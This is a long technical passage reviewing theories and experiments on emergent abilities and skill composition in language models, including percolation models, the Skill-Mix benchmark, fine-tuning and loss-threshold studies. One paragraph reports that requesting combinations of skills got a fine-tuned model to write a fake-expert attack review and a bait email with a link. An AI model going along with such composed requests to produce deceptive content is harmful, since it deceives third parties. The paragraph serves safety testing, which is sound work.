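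The step from cluster sizes to ranks is questionable. If cluster sizes fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the largest cluster contains about 60% of all the data. But at the percolation threshold, the largest cluster should hold a share of the grid that approaches zero as the grid grows, as it does in a random graph. The discrepancy arises because Brill ranks clusters by the share of points that lie in clusters of at least a given size. Counting the clusters themselves gives the k-th largest a size proportional to k^(−2/3), with most of the data in small clusters. The derivation of the exponents 1 and 1/2 then fails.

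The paper's experiment can't settle this. Brill simulated 316 clusters at the percolation threshold, gave each point a value that differs from its neighbour's by a random amount, and predicted unseen values from the nearest known point. Over 50 random datasets, the error fell with data and capacity as the theory predicts. But the simulation grew each cluster from a random starting point, which favours large clusters exactly as the disputed step assumes. The prediction method was also given a complete map of every cluster, and Brill fitted a separate scale factor for each one. The experiment used no neural network, so the result confirms the algebra that follows from the assumed cluster sizes but provides little evidence about how networks learn.

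Brill's later paper *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) uses the fractal shapes of clusters near the threshold as a quantitative model of how real data are distributed. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) proposes using such clusters as artificial data for interpretability research, which studies what networks represent internally.

For emergent abilities, the important difference between the two uses of percolation is the control variable. In the experiment of Lubana and colleagues, training adds links, and the model's ability changes when the number of links passes a threshold. In Brill's theory, the links are part of the data, so a larger model doesn't add any. It learns more clusters and learns each of them better, but it never crosses the percolation threshold, so the theory predicts no general jump at any scale.

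An ability that depends on one cluster could still improve abruptly at the scale where a model first learns that cluster. Brill expects this to be unusual, because a model improves on many clusters in parallel and learns each function gradually. Many inputs also fit several clusters, which smooths the curve further. Michaud and colleagues also found gradual improvement on most tokens in the Pythia models.

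## Tests of combining skills in real language models

Researchers who study real language models can't count skills or links as Lubana and colleagues did, so they write a list of skills and ask a model to use several at once. Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, published one such test, *Skill-Mix*, in October 2023. Arora and Goyal's theory was one of its inspirations.

### How Skill-Mix works

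The researchers took the list's 101 skills from Wikipedia and from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, pragmatics (how context affects meaning) and theory of mind (reasoning about other people's thoughts). Examples are metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). Every skill appears on Wikipedia, so any large model was probably trained on text about it. The researchers left out skills that occur in almost any text, are hard to grade, or combine badly with others, such as situational irony. A second list contains 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire.

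For each item, the researchers draw k skills and one topic at random. They give the model a definition and an example of each skill and ask for a short, natural text on the topic that displays all of them. In a second message, they ask the model to improve its answer and keep it to k − 1 sentences.

One item with k = 4 asked for a text about duelling that displays self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (applying a mostly true generalisation to a particular case) and common knowledge of physics. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He says that he is nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and that only an uneven battlefield could make him lose. The answer had one sentence too many, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check it. The researchers themselves took more than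 seven minutes on average to answer an item with k = 4.

An answer can earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model had three attempts at an item, and only the best one counted. The main score is the share of items that earned full marks.

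To check the grading, five researchers marked five of GPT-4's own answers, worth 35 points in total. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by 0.257 of a point, and the standard deviation among the humans was 0.261. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is a reasonable grader. The check is weak, because GPT-4's answers earn most of the available points at this size, and a grader that always gave full marks might have come about as close to the human average. The humans were also stricter than GPT-4 about whether a text made sense.

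### Scores by number of skills

The table shows the percentage of items that received full marks when GPT-4 graded them. The researchers generally stopped testing a model once its score fell below 5%.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
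| LLaMA-2-70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Falcon-180B | 27 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Qwen-14B | 16 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Tigerbot-70B | 6 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter less often with each additional skill. The formula p^k also predicts a constant percentage drop per skill, but a much smaller one. GPT-4's score of 94% on pairs implies a per-skill accuracy of 0.97, which would give 83% on six skills, but it scored 29%. As with two-hop questions and running totals, combining skills seems to be harder than accuracy on the separate skills would suggest.

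Each score uses the best of three attempts, so it overstates how well a model does on one try. If the attempts are independent, GPT-4's 36% on five skills corresponds to about 14% per attempt.

The models in the table are much weaker than those of 2026, and no Skill-Mix scores for today's leading models seem to be public. One run in *Skill Neologisms* used GPT-5 as the grader, but it tested a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on only two skills.

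### Whether larger models combine more skills

The LLaMA-2 family gives the cleanest comparison because its three models share their training data and methods. The score on pairs of skills rose from 5% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 70 billion. On three skills the models scored 0%, 5% and 2%, so the test was too hard to distinguish them.

On Skill-Mix, GPT-4 scored 52% when combining four skills and GPT-3.5 scored 53% when combining two. This resembles Arora and Goyal's prediction that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. But OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count or loss, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 was ten or a hundred times the scale of GPT-3.5. The LLaMA-2 models can't test the prediction either, because they have different parameter counts but the same training data. Skill-Mix is also a writing task, which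 Arora and Goyal's theorem doesn't cover.

Factors other than size also matter. Falcon-180B did no better on pairs of skills than LLaMA-2-70B, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Xwin-LM-70B, which was built on LLaMA-2-70B and is the same size, scored 22% on three skills, compared with 2% for LLaMA-2-70B. Yu and colleagues suspect that Xwin-LM's developers fine-tuned it on answers from OpenAI's models.

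### Whether the combinations were in the training data

Skill-Mix is also the main evidence that GPT-4 produces combinations it has never seen. Yu and colleagues estimated how many passages in a large training collection would show k given skills on a given topic:

expected passages = p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the average share of passages that show a given skill, p_t is the average share on a given topic, and L is the number of sentences in the collection. The researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens modeled on the training data of the first LLaMA models. They drew random three-sentence passages and asked GPT-4 whether each showed a particular skill or was on a particular topic. After removing the 17 skills that occurred in at least 5% of passages, they estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion.

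| Skills (k) | Expected passages with these skills on this topic | Expected passages with these skills on any topic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

With five skills, at most about 7% of the possible items have a matching passage in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the items that used only the rarer skills. Even if it had copied every matching passage, 5 of every 12 correct answers would be new. With six skills, it earned full marks on 8%, and almost none of those answers could have had a matching passage.

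The second column, calculated from the same estimates, narrows the claim. A typical set of five skills would occur about 31 times in the collection across all topics, so the novelty at k = 5 comes from the topic. A typical set becomes likely to be absent altogether only at six skills.

The result for five skills is fragile. The filtered scores seem to cover only those of the original 100 items that contained no common skill. At k = 5 that would be about 39 items, so a score of 12% would be about five correct answers. GPT-4 may also have trained on far more text than RedPajama contains. With ten times as much text, the expected number of passages would be 0.7 and the argument for five skills would fail. The argument for six skills would still hold, since the expected number would be only 0.01.

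The formula also assumes that skills occur independently. Yu and colleagues checked this for pairs of skills but not for larger groups, because of the cost. If each further skill were a little over twice as likely once the others were present, the estimate for six skills would rise about 50-fold, and the conclusion that more than a third of the answers are new would be in doubt. The long tail of combinations that Wei, Du and colleagues describe suggests that some skills do tend to occur together, although a random draw from 101 skills will mostly produce uncommon combinations.

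### Mention, overlap and length

A model can get credit for mentioning a skill without using it. In one answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that two duellists "introduced a red herring", which names the device but isn't an example of it. When the answers were regraded with no point for any skill named in the text, GPT-4's score on five skills fell from 36% to 24%, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and Xwin on three skills halved, to 10% and 11%. The ranking hardly changed, so mentions inflated the scores but don't account for GPT-4's lead over the other models.

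The choice of grader also affects the scores. LLaMA-2-13B scored 33% on combinations of four skills when LLaMA-2-70B graded its answers, but 2% when GPT-4 did. LLaMA-2-70B was a lenient grader, especially of models in its own family. It also interpreted some skill names in their everyday sense. For example, it gave credit for a "complex question", which in rhetoric is a loaded question with a hidden assumption, because the question was complicated. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 more reliable when they checked samples by hand.

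The 101 skills also overlap, and not all are elementary. The full list includes "fallacy" alongside more than a dozen particular fallacies, so a text with a straw man displays two skills at once. The "accident" fallacy is by definition a misuse of a statistical syllogism, which is also on the list. A "logical proposition" is any statement that is true or false, so most sentences contain one. The number of independent skills in an item can therefore be smaller than k, and nobody has measured by how much. Removing the 17 most common skills solves part of the problem. Under the stricter grading, it lowered GPT-4's score for combining five skills from 24% to 12%, but left its score for four about the same.

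Models could also score low because they fail to follow instructions, such as the limit on length. Yu and colleagues report a second score that still requires every skill but allows a failure on one of the other three points. For GPT-4 on five skills, this raises the score only from 36% to 38%, so nearly all its failures came from not showing the skills. This explanation is more plausible for weaker models. GPT-3.5's score on five skills rises from 4% to 16%, and Tigerbot's score on pairs rises from 6% to 29%. The length limit can't easily explain why scores fall as k grows, because it loosens from one sentence for two skills to five sentences for six.

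### Fine-tuning on small combinations

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, asked whether a model of fixed size can learn to combine more skills. They divided the list into 53 training skills, mostly literary and rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills, such as logic, common sense and theory of mind. GPT-4 wrote texts that displayed one, two or three skills, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on these texts, in which the held-out skills appeared only on their own.

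The table shows the percentage of items that earned full marks on combinations of held-out skills and held-out topics. Answers earned no point for a skill they mentioned by name.

| Model and fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, none | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one to three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
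| Mistral-7B, none | 85 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, single skills | 97 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Both models improved on four and five skills, although no training text had more than three. The gain on three skills is also much larger than the gain from scale within the LLaMA-2 family, where a tenfold increase in parameters barely changed the score. Any theory in which the number of skills a model can combine depends only on scale or average loss would have to explain this.

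After training on single skills, LLaMA-2-13B's success on individual training skills rose from 52% to 87%. The formula p^k predicts that its success on pairs of these skills would rise from 27% to 76%, but it fell from 17% to 15%. Mistral-7B did improve on pairs of training skills, from 18% to 43%. The length limit may contribute to LLaMA-2-13B's failure to improve on pairs, since a pair has to fit in one sentence, the same length allowed for a single skill.

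LLaMA-2-13B learned more from texts with more skills. It scored 11% on four skills drawn from the whole list after training on 8,000 texts with one to three skills each, but only 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two.

GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so the fine-tuned models might have learned a style that GPT-4 grades highly. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus regrade the LLaMA-2 answers. The gains remained, but the graders disagreed a lot about individual answers. When answers had to combine three skills, Claude gave the fine-tuned model full marks on 57% of items, GPT-4 on 33%, and both on 29%.

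Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. They present one sample answer as evidence that the fine-tuned model combines skills and doesn't merely get past the grader, but the answer seems closer to a short list of examples reused from the prompt. The item asked for a text about plumbers that displays an accusation of hypocrisy, a categorical syllogism (a conclusion drawn from two premises), an aphorism and self-motivation. In the prompt, the examples of three of these skills concerned smoking, the proverb "Pride goeth before a fall" and a reward of video games, and the model's answer used all three. Its syllogism began "No plumber is a mechanic, and all plumbers fix pipes" and concluded that no mechanic is a plumber, which the first premise already states.

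The untuned model may also have been able to combine the skills already, but not to fit them into a few sentences on request. In that case, fine-tuning taught the format, and Skill-Mix underestimates what models can do. The held-out skills are also fairly close to the training skills, and Zhao and colleagues call them "near relatives". For example, the accident fallacy was a training skill and the statistical syllogism was held out.

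The researchers also point out that this matters for safety testing, because most benchmarks ask a model directly for harmful text, while a user could instead request a combination of skills that produces it. When they requested a short review that combined a false claim of expertise, an appeal to authority and jargon, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 wrote one that attacked a shop in the name of an invented specialist. It also wrote a bait email, aimed at sushi enthusiasts, that contained a link. The original model could not fulfil either request.

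Yu and colleagues released only 10 of Skill-Mix's skills and 10 of its topics so that developers could not train for the test. The later paper prints both lists in full, which makes new scores harder to interpret.

### Skills that a model learns separately

Another way to test combination is to teach a model two skills separately and then ask it to use both. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found that new digit skills rarely worked together in one call, and that weak individual skills didn't explain the failures. The same skills did combine with operations that the model already knew and had met in training, with a median accuracy of 100% in either order. The experiment can't show whether these combinations worked because the partner skill was familiar or because of how the model stores it.

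The order of the skills also mattered. When the researchers repeated their test with the method and base model of *Skill Neologisms*, which had reported successful combinations, pairs worked 44% to 90% of the time in one order and about 13% in the other. An average over both orders would hide this difference. Links between skills in a network like Nayak and Varshney's have no direction, so under their theory both orders would be equally easy.

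### Skills that a model learns from its prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether models can combine skills they learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, an asterisk before a pair of words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after the pair means "swap the words". Given "Rich Humble" with both symbols, the model should answer "Proud Poor". The models can already identify opposites, but they have to infer from the prompt what the symbols mean.

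The researchers tested 12 open models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks of this type. They varied the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30 and of the combined task from 0 to 10. More combined examples helped, as expected, but more simple examples made most models worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy on the combined tasks fell by 7.5% as the number of simple examples of each kind increased from 2 to 30.

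The wrong answers suggest why, as models often applied only one of the two operations. More examples of an operation made them more likely to apply it alone. They matched the question to examples mainly by its symbols. Examples with the intermediate step written out did not reliably help, because a model could attach a simple example to the wrong step. Accuracy improved significantly when Liu and colleagues rewrote each simple example as a combined example with the missing step marked by a special symbol.

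Since the rewritten prompts involve the same skills, the models failed largely because they did not recognise that the question called for both. Theories based on counting skills or links don't account for this, because they assume that a model with the necessary skills and connections will use them. The prompts are also unusual, and when they contain no combined example, they don't explain that two symbols mean two operations. Someone who wanted a model to combine two operations would normally say so.

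### Reinforcement learning on chained problems

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers instead of showing it text to imitate. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches language models new skills or only makes them use existing ones more often. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* argues that it can teach new skills by combining ones the model already has. The researchers used an artificial setting to control the difficulty of the tasks and ensure the model had not seen them before. In this setting, a model that can work out f(x) and g(x) separately learns to work out f(g(x)).

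*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as in tension with this. Each problem was a chain of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, with each answer feeding into the next calculation. Two versions of a model learned the individual calculations from examples, and one of them also saw two-part problems. Both then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Only the version that had seen two-part problems improved on these longer chains, although both had the individual skills.

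A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gets right. A model that joins two parts correctly one time in twenty will solve a four-part chain, which has three joins, about once in 8,000 attempts, so it will almost never be rewarded. A model that joins them correctly half the time will solve one chain in eight. If this explanation is right, the two studies need not conflict, provided that the model in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* started with problems easy enough for it to solve occasionally. A modest gain in joining skills could then determine whether further training has any effect, which could make the resulting ability appear abruptly.

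*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary problems whose answers a program can check. It joined pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. At several model sizes, models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained only on the original problems. The reward depends only on the final answer, but a model has to solve the first problem to reach it, so the reward also encourages correct intermediate steps. As in the fine-tuning experiments on Skill-Mix, training on small combinations helped with larger ones. These gains all came from changing the training, so they don't measure how the size of the combinations a model can handle grows with scale.

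## Whether any predicted threshold has been found in real language models

Skill-Mix and the fine-tuning experiments show which combinations of skills a model can handle, but they don't increase a theory's control variable until it crosses a predicted value. Nobody seems to have done that with a model trained on ordinary text. The table lists what each theory predicts and how far researchers have checked it.

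| Theory | Control variable | Predicted threshold or shift | What a check must measure | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied steps | Per-step accuracy p | Half of attempts succeed at p = 2^(−1/n); doubling the steps halves the permissible error | Accuracy on each step after correct steps, in models of several sizes | Mostly the effect of task length, including METR's horizon ratios |
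| Arora and Goyal's skill-text graph | Excess loss | No jump; combinations double in size with each tenfold scale-up | Independent skills per text, and competence on combinations at a known loss | Some of the premises; Skill-Mix tests writing, which the theorem doesn't cover |
| Liao and colleagues' cascade | Training texts per skill | A jump if texts need more than 2.7 skills on average, for example at 2.5 texts per skill when they need five | The number of skills and the skills per text | Equations only |
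| Quantization model | Data or parameters | A separate threshold for each skill; half the frequency needs twice the data | How often each skill is useful in the training text | Small networks on parity tasks; weak support in Pythia |
| Nayak and Varshney's linked skills | Links per skill | One link per skill | Co-occurrences of every pair of skills, and each skill's level | The ratio of tokens to parameters, at one computing budget |
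| Lubana and colleagues' percolation on pairs | Different entity-property pairs seen | The square root of entities × properties | Pairs in the training text, and the model's judgement of unseen pairs | The shift, in a two-layer transformer on an artificial language |
| Brill's percolation in the data | None that training changes | No general jump; a data exponent of 0.5 for the loss | Loss exponents | Measured data exponents are lower, at 0.28 to 0.37 |

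### What nobody can count

To test the cascade on a real corpus, a researcher would need to know how many skills the language has and how many each text requires. The predicted threshold is 2.5 texts per skill if each text requires five skills and 86 if each requires ten, so miscounting the skills per text by a factor of two would shift the threshold by a factor of about 35.

A researcher could ask a language model to tag passages with the skills they require, as Yu and colleagues did for Skill-Mix. This gives rough frequencies for single skills, but it is unreliable for pairs of skills, which form the links in Nayak and Varshney's theory. Suppose two unrelated skills each occur in 1% of passages, and the model never misses a skill but wrongly reports each one in 1% of the passages that lack it. About 0.01% of passages contain both skills, but the model reports both in about 0.04%, so about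 three-quarters of the pairs it reports are false.

Pairs of entities and properties are easier to count because they are words. Lubana and colleagues use a matrix whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so each entry could record how much of a real corpus shows that pair. In the conclusion of their 2024 preprint, they ask whether researchers could identify the structures behind abilities in open models such as Pythia and use them to predict when abilities appear. They suggest starting with abilities that require similar knowledge and combine it in new ways. Nobody seems to have published a test of this proposal.

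Pythia is well suited to the test because its developers trained it on a public text collection, the Pile. They also saved copies of each model at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens. A researcher could choose a class of things, list its entities and properties, and count the pairs that had appeared in the training text before each copy was saved. They could then check when the model starts to treat valid but unseen pairs as likely.

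The threshold would be uninformative for most classes because it is so low that almost any ability would appear after it. With 100 entities and 1,000 properties, it is about 316 pairs. If one sentence per million tokens showed a new pair, the model would pass the threshold at about step 150, when it had barely begun to learn.

The shift is a better thing to test. Among classes that the text mentions equally often, the model should begin to generalise at times proportional to the square root of (entities × properties). If the timing instead depended on how often the text mentions each entity, or on the size of the model, percolation on pairs would be the wrong explanation for ordinary text.

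Another set of open models could show whether a threshold depends on the training data or on the network's architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) released 1,314 saved copies of models with three architectures, the transformer used in Pythia and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All the models were trained on the same web text, six times each with different random seeds. If an ability depends only on which links the text contains, it should appear after about the same amount of text in all three architectures.

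### Copies of a model that differ only by chance

Testing for a predicted threshold would take many training runs, because the size at which an ability appears differs from run to run, as Zhao and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (ICML 2026). In one experiment, they trained 200 copies of a network at each size to add long numbers. Networks with one layer did sums of the trained lengths perfectly but never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were.

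When the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some copies suddenly succeeded while others still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum size needed to learn the task, although the typical copy succeeded only at a larger size. On a second task, counting, with the same data and settings, one random seed produced a jump with scale and another a nearly straight line.

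Suppose, for example, that a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and that the chances of a model learning a given ability are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, from the smallest size to the largest. Two developers who did this independently would see the ability first appear at the same size only 24% of the time. Some of the differences between model families in where abilities appear may therefore be due to luck.

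The cascade and percolation theories place the threshold in the data, so copies of a model that are the same size and have seen similar text should cross it together. The cascade theory allows some copies to cross while others don't, because a learner exactly at the jump is as likely to stall as to finish. But with 10,000 skills, random differences between sets of texts would blur the threshold by only about 1%.

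Scores varied between copies of the Qwen2.5 models over a wider range of task data. Copies of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text. At 5%, most copies scored near 0%, and above 20% all of them scored at or above chance. This range could therefore be as wide as a factor of four, which fits a cascade only if it involves just a few skills.

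Experiments on English grammar show a similar split. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. When 10% of the other sentences in the training text hinted at the correct rule, average accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual copies of the model scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so each had mostly settled on one rule. Even when all the hints favoured the correct rule, some copies learned the other one. A theory that treats a skill as either present or absent does not account for a competing rule that also fits the training examples.

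In the study by Baherwani and colleagues, whether a smaller Pythia model learned to continue a repeated sequence also depended on chance, but all ten copies learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The pattern was similar on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Most of these tests used a single prompt per task, but the researchers checked that the findings also hold with several.

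The researchers attribute the jumps to learning where to attend, and tested this on an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sharp drops, each when the network learned which inputs mattered for one output. Different copies of the network learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

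This suggests a control variable that a researcher can set, at least in artificial tasks. Networks could always learn patterns that involved very few inputs or nearly all of them, but intermediate patterns became harder as the number of inputs grew, and networks couldn't learn them with 32 inputs. This variable is as hard to measure in natural language as the number of skills, because no single attention pattern is correct. The results still count against theories based only on links in the training text, because those theories don't explain why one copy of a network learns a task while another of the same size never does.

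### Abilities that appear at a common loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed using loss instead of model size as the control variable. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and did 28 more runs with smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 test sets, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

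On eight of the test sets, including the trivia questions of TriviaQA, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On the two exams, the probability models gave to the right option also stayed flat until that point, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without any progress on the task.

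Multiple-choice format is probably not the whole explanation either. RACE, a reading comprehension test, has the same format as MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four test sets on which scores improved late are harder.

The evidence for a common threshold comes from only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller runs got clearly above chance on the four late test sets. Those test sets cover only two kinds of task in two languages. The value 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be used to predict the threshold for another model family. Du and colleagues also checked Meta's LLaMA models using published plots, and found that the largest did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training. They suggest that smoothing in the plots may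 be the cause.

The finding that models with equal loss have equal scores supports Arora and Goyal's use of loss as the control variable. In their theorem, average competence rises smoothly as loss falls, so it doesn't explain the flat stretch. Multiplying per-step accuracies could produce a flat stretch on GSM8K, where a solution has several steps, but it doesn't explain one in the probability of a single multiple-choice option.

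Theories based on counts of texts or co-occurrences are harder to reconcile with a threshold at a fixed loss, because larger models reach a given loss after much less text. By the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 480 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.2, while one with 32 billion parameters needs about 39 billion. Those models would have seen very different numbers of texts per skill and links between skills. If they begin to solve MMLU questions at the same loss, the amount of text alone can't be the control variable.

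Two models with the same loss on the same text would be a counterexample to the loss threshold if one performed above chance on a task and the other at chance. Zhao and colleagues came close to finding one in their Qwen2.5 experiment, where the training losses of 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster but their losses on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. This doesn't directly refute the threshold, because the copies started from a model that had already finished its main training. It does suggest that the common loss found by Du and colleagues describes typical models and doesn't determine what each model can do.

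### The order in which skills appear

Theories that can't predict when an ability will appear might still predict which abilities come first. Liu and colleagues built 91 small tasks, 53 simple ones and 38 that chain simple ones together, and compared the order in which different model families learned them. For each model, they tested about 20 copies saved during the first trillion tokens of training and recorded when the model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task, 80% in the main comparison.

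The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The table of correlations covers ten models, although the text counts nine.) Two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more computer code, had a correlation of 0.87. In the quantization model, the order of learning depends on how often each skill is useful, so different mixtures should change it. This high correlation doesn't refute the quantization model, because the simple tasks may be about equally common in both mixtures. A clearer test would make a skill that is usually learned late more common in the training text and check whether models learn it earlier.

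The finding also depends on how researchers define the moment of learning. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined it as reaching a share of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They argue that a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still being bad at a task. This is a reasonable objection to the relative measure, but the shared order still exists only under the fixed one.

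If tasks emerged in random order with no ties, a task combining two others would come after both of them a third of the time and before both a third of the time. The observed shares were 71% and 4%. This is good evidence that combined tasks tend to emerge later, although the test is biased towards that conclusion in two ways. It counts a combined task that emerges at the same saved copy as its parts as agreement, and ties are common with only 20 copies. It also places all tasks that a model never learns together at the end, which tends to put hard combinations after their parts. All three cases in which a combination came before both of its parts involved the task of giving a word's first letter, which may be hard for other reasons, such as the way models divide words into tokens.

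The ordering has already failed as a strict rule, but Liu and colleagues treat it as a tendency and don't say how many exceptions would refute it. The long sequence of separate gains fits the quantization model more easily than a single cascade, in which most skills arrive together.

They also predicted the learning curves of 26 combined tasks that they had left out. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity on prompts that it answered correctly, and estimated the missing curve from the curves of other tasks with similar activity in the same model. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The method uses the other tasks' learning curves from the same training run and some correct answers to the combined task, so this is not a forecast of a future model.

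When the researchers predicted performance on combined tasks from simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one 7-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.068 to 0.208. The combined tasks therefore share something that the simple tasks lack, which may be the difficulty of joining steps. The same data would allow a more direct test of whether accuracies multiply. For each saved copy of the model, one could multiply the accuracies on the two parts and compare the product with the accuracy on the combination. If accuracy on the combinations were well below the product throughout training, p^n would fail for models as they learn, as it already does for two-hop questions.

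### Sudden reorganisation within a prompt

In some experiments on real language models, researchers can count every link because they write the links into the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a task they call graph tracing. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk over the grid, and the model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. The score was the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

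The score rose slowly at first, then much faster once the prompt reached a certain length. The curve didn't fit the simple explanation that the model copies a word's neighbours after seeing the word either once or twice. The model's internal representations of the words also changed to match the layout of the grid. Park and colleagues measured this by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. That sum reached its minimum shortly before the score began to rise quickly. On larger grids the change came at longer prompt lengths, which followed a power law in the length of the grid's side.

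Park and colleagues suggest percolation as a possible explanation. They show that if the links form several separate clusters, representations that minimise the distances encode only which cluster each word belongs to. The layout of the grid would therefore appear only after a large cluster had formed. They call the analogy "still loose", because their grids are small and a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100.

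The random walk is a further problem for the analogy, because each step starts where the last one ended. The links shown in the prompt therefore always form a single connected cluster, and separate clusters never merge. Percolation could still apply if the model registers a link only after it has appeared several times, because the registered links might then be disconnected. The power law is also weak evidence for percolation. On a square grid, the number of links needed for percolation and the number of steps needed to visit each word a fixed number of times both grow in proportion to the number of words.

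*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) extends the experiment and reports that models often can't use such representations flexibly, even after they form. With some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early in the prompt and then degraded. Percolation alone can't produce this decline, because adding links never shrinks a cluster.

A stricter test seems feasible with current models. The prompt would list random pairs of neighbours, as Park and colleagues did for words arranged in a ring, so that separate clusters could form. On a large square grid, a giant component appears when half of the links are present. A grid of 1,600 words has 3,120 links, and about 2,200 random pairs would cover half of them. A ring of 1,600 words breaks into pieces when only a few links are missing, so a cluster that holds most of the words needs roughly 10,000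 pairs. Both prompts fit within the 128,000 tokens that Llama-3.1 accepts. Percolation therefore predicts that the change will take almost five times as many pairs for the ring as for the grid. If it took the same number for both, the model would be responding to how often it had seen each word, and the percolation explanation would be wrong.
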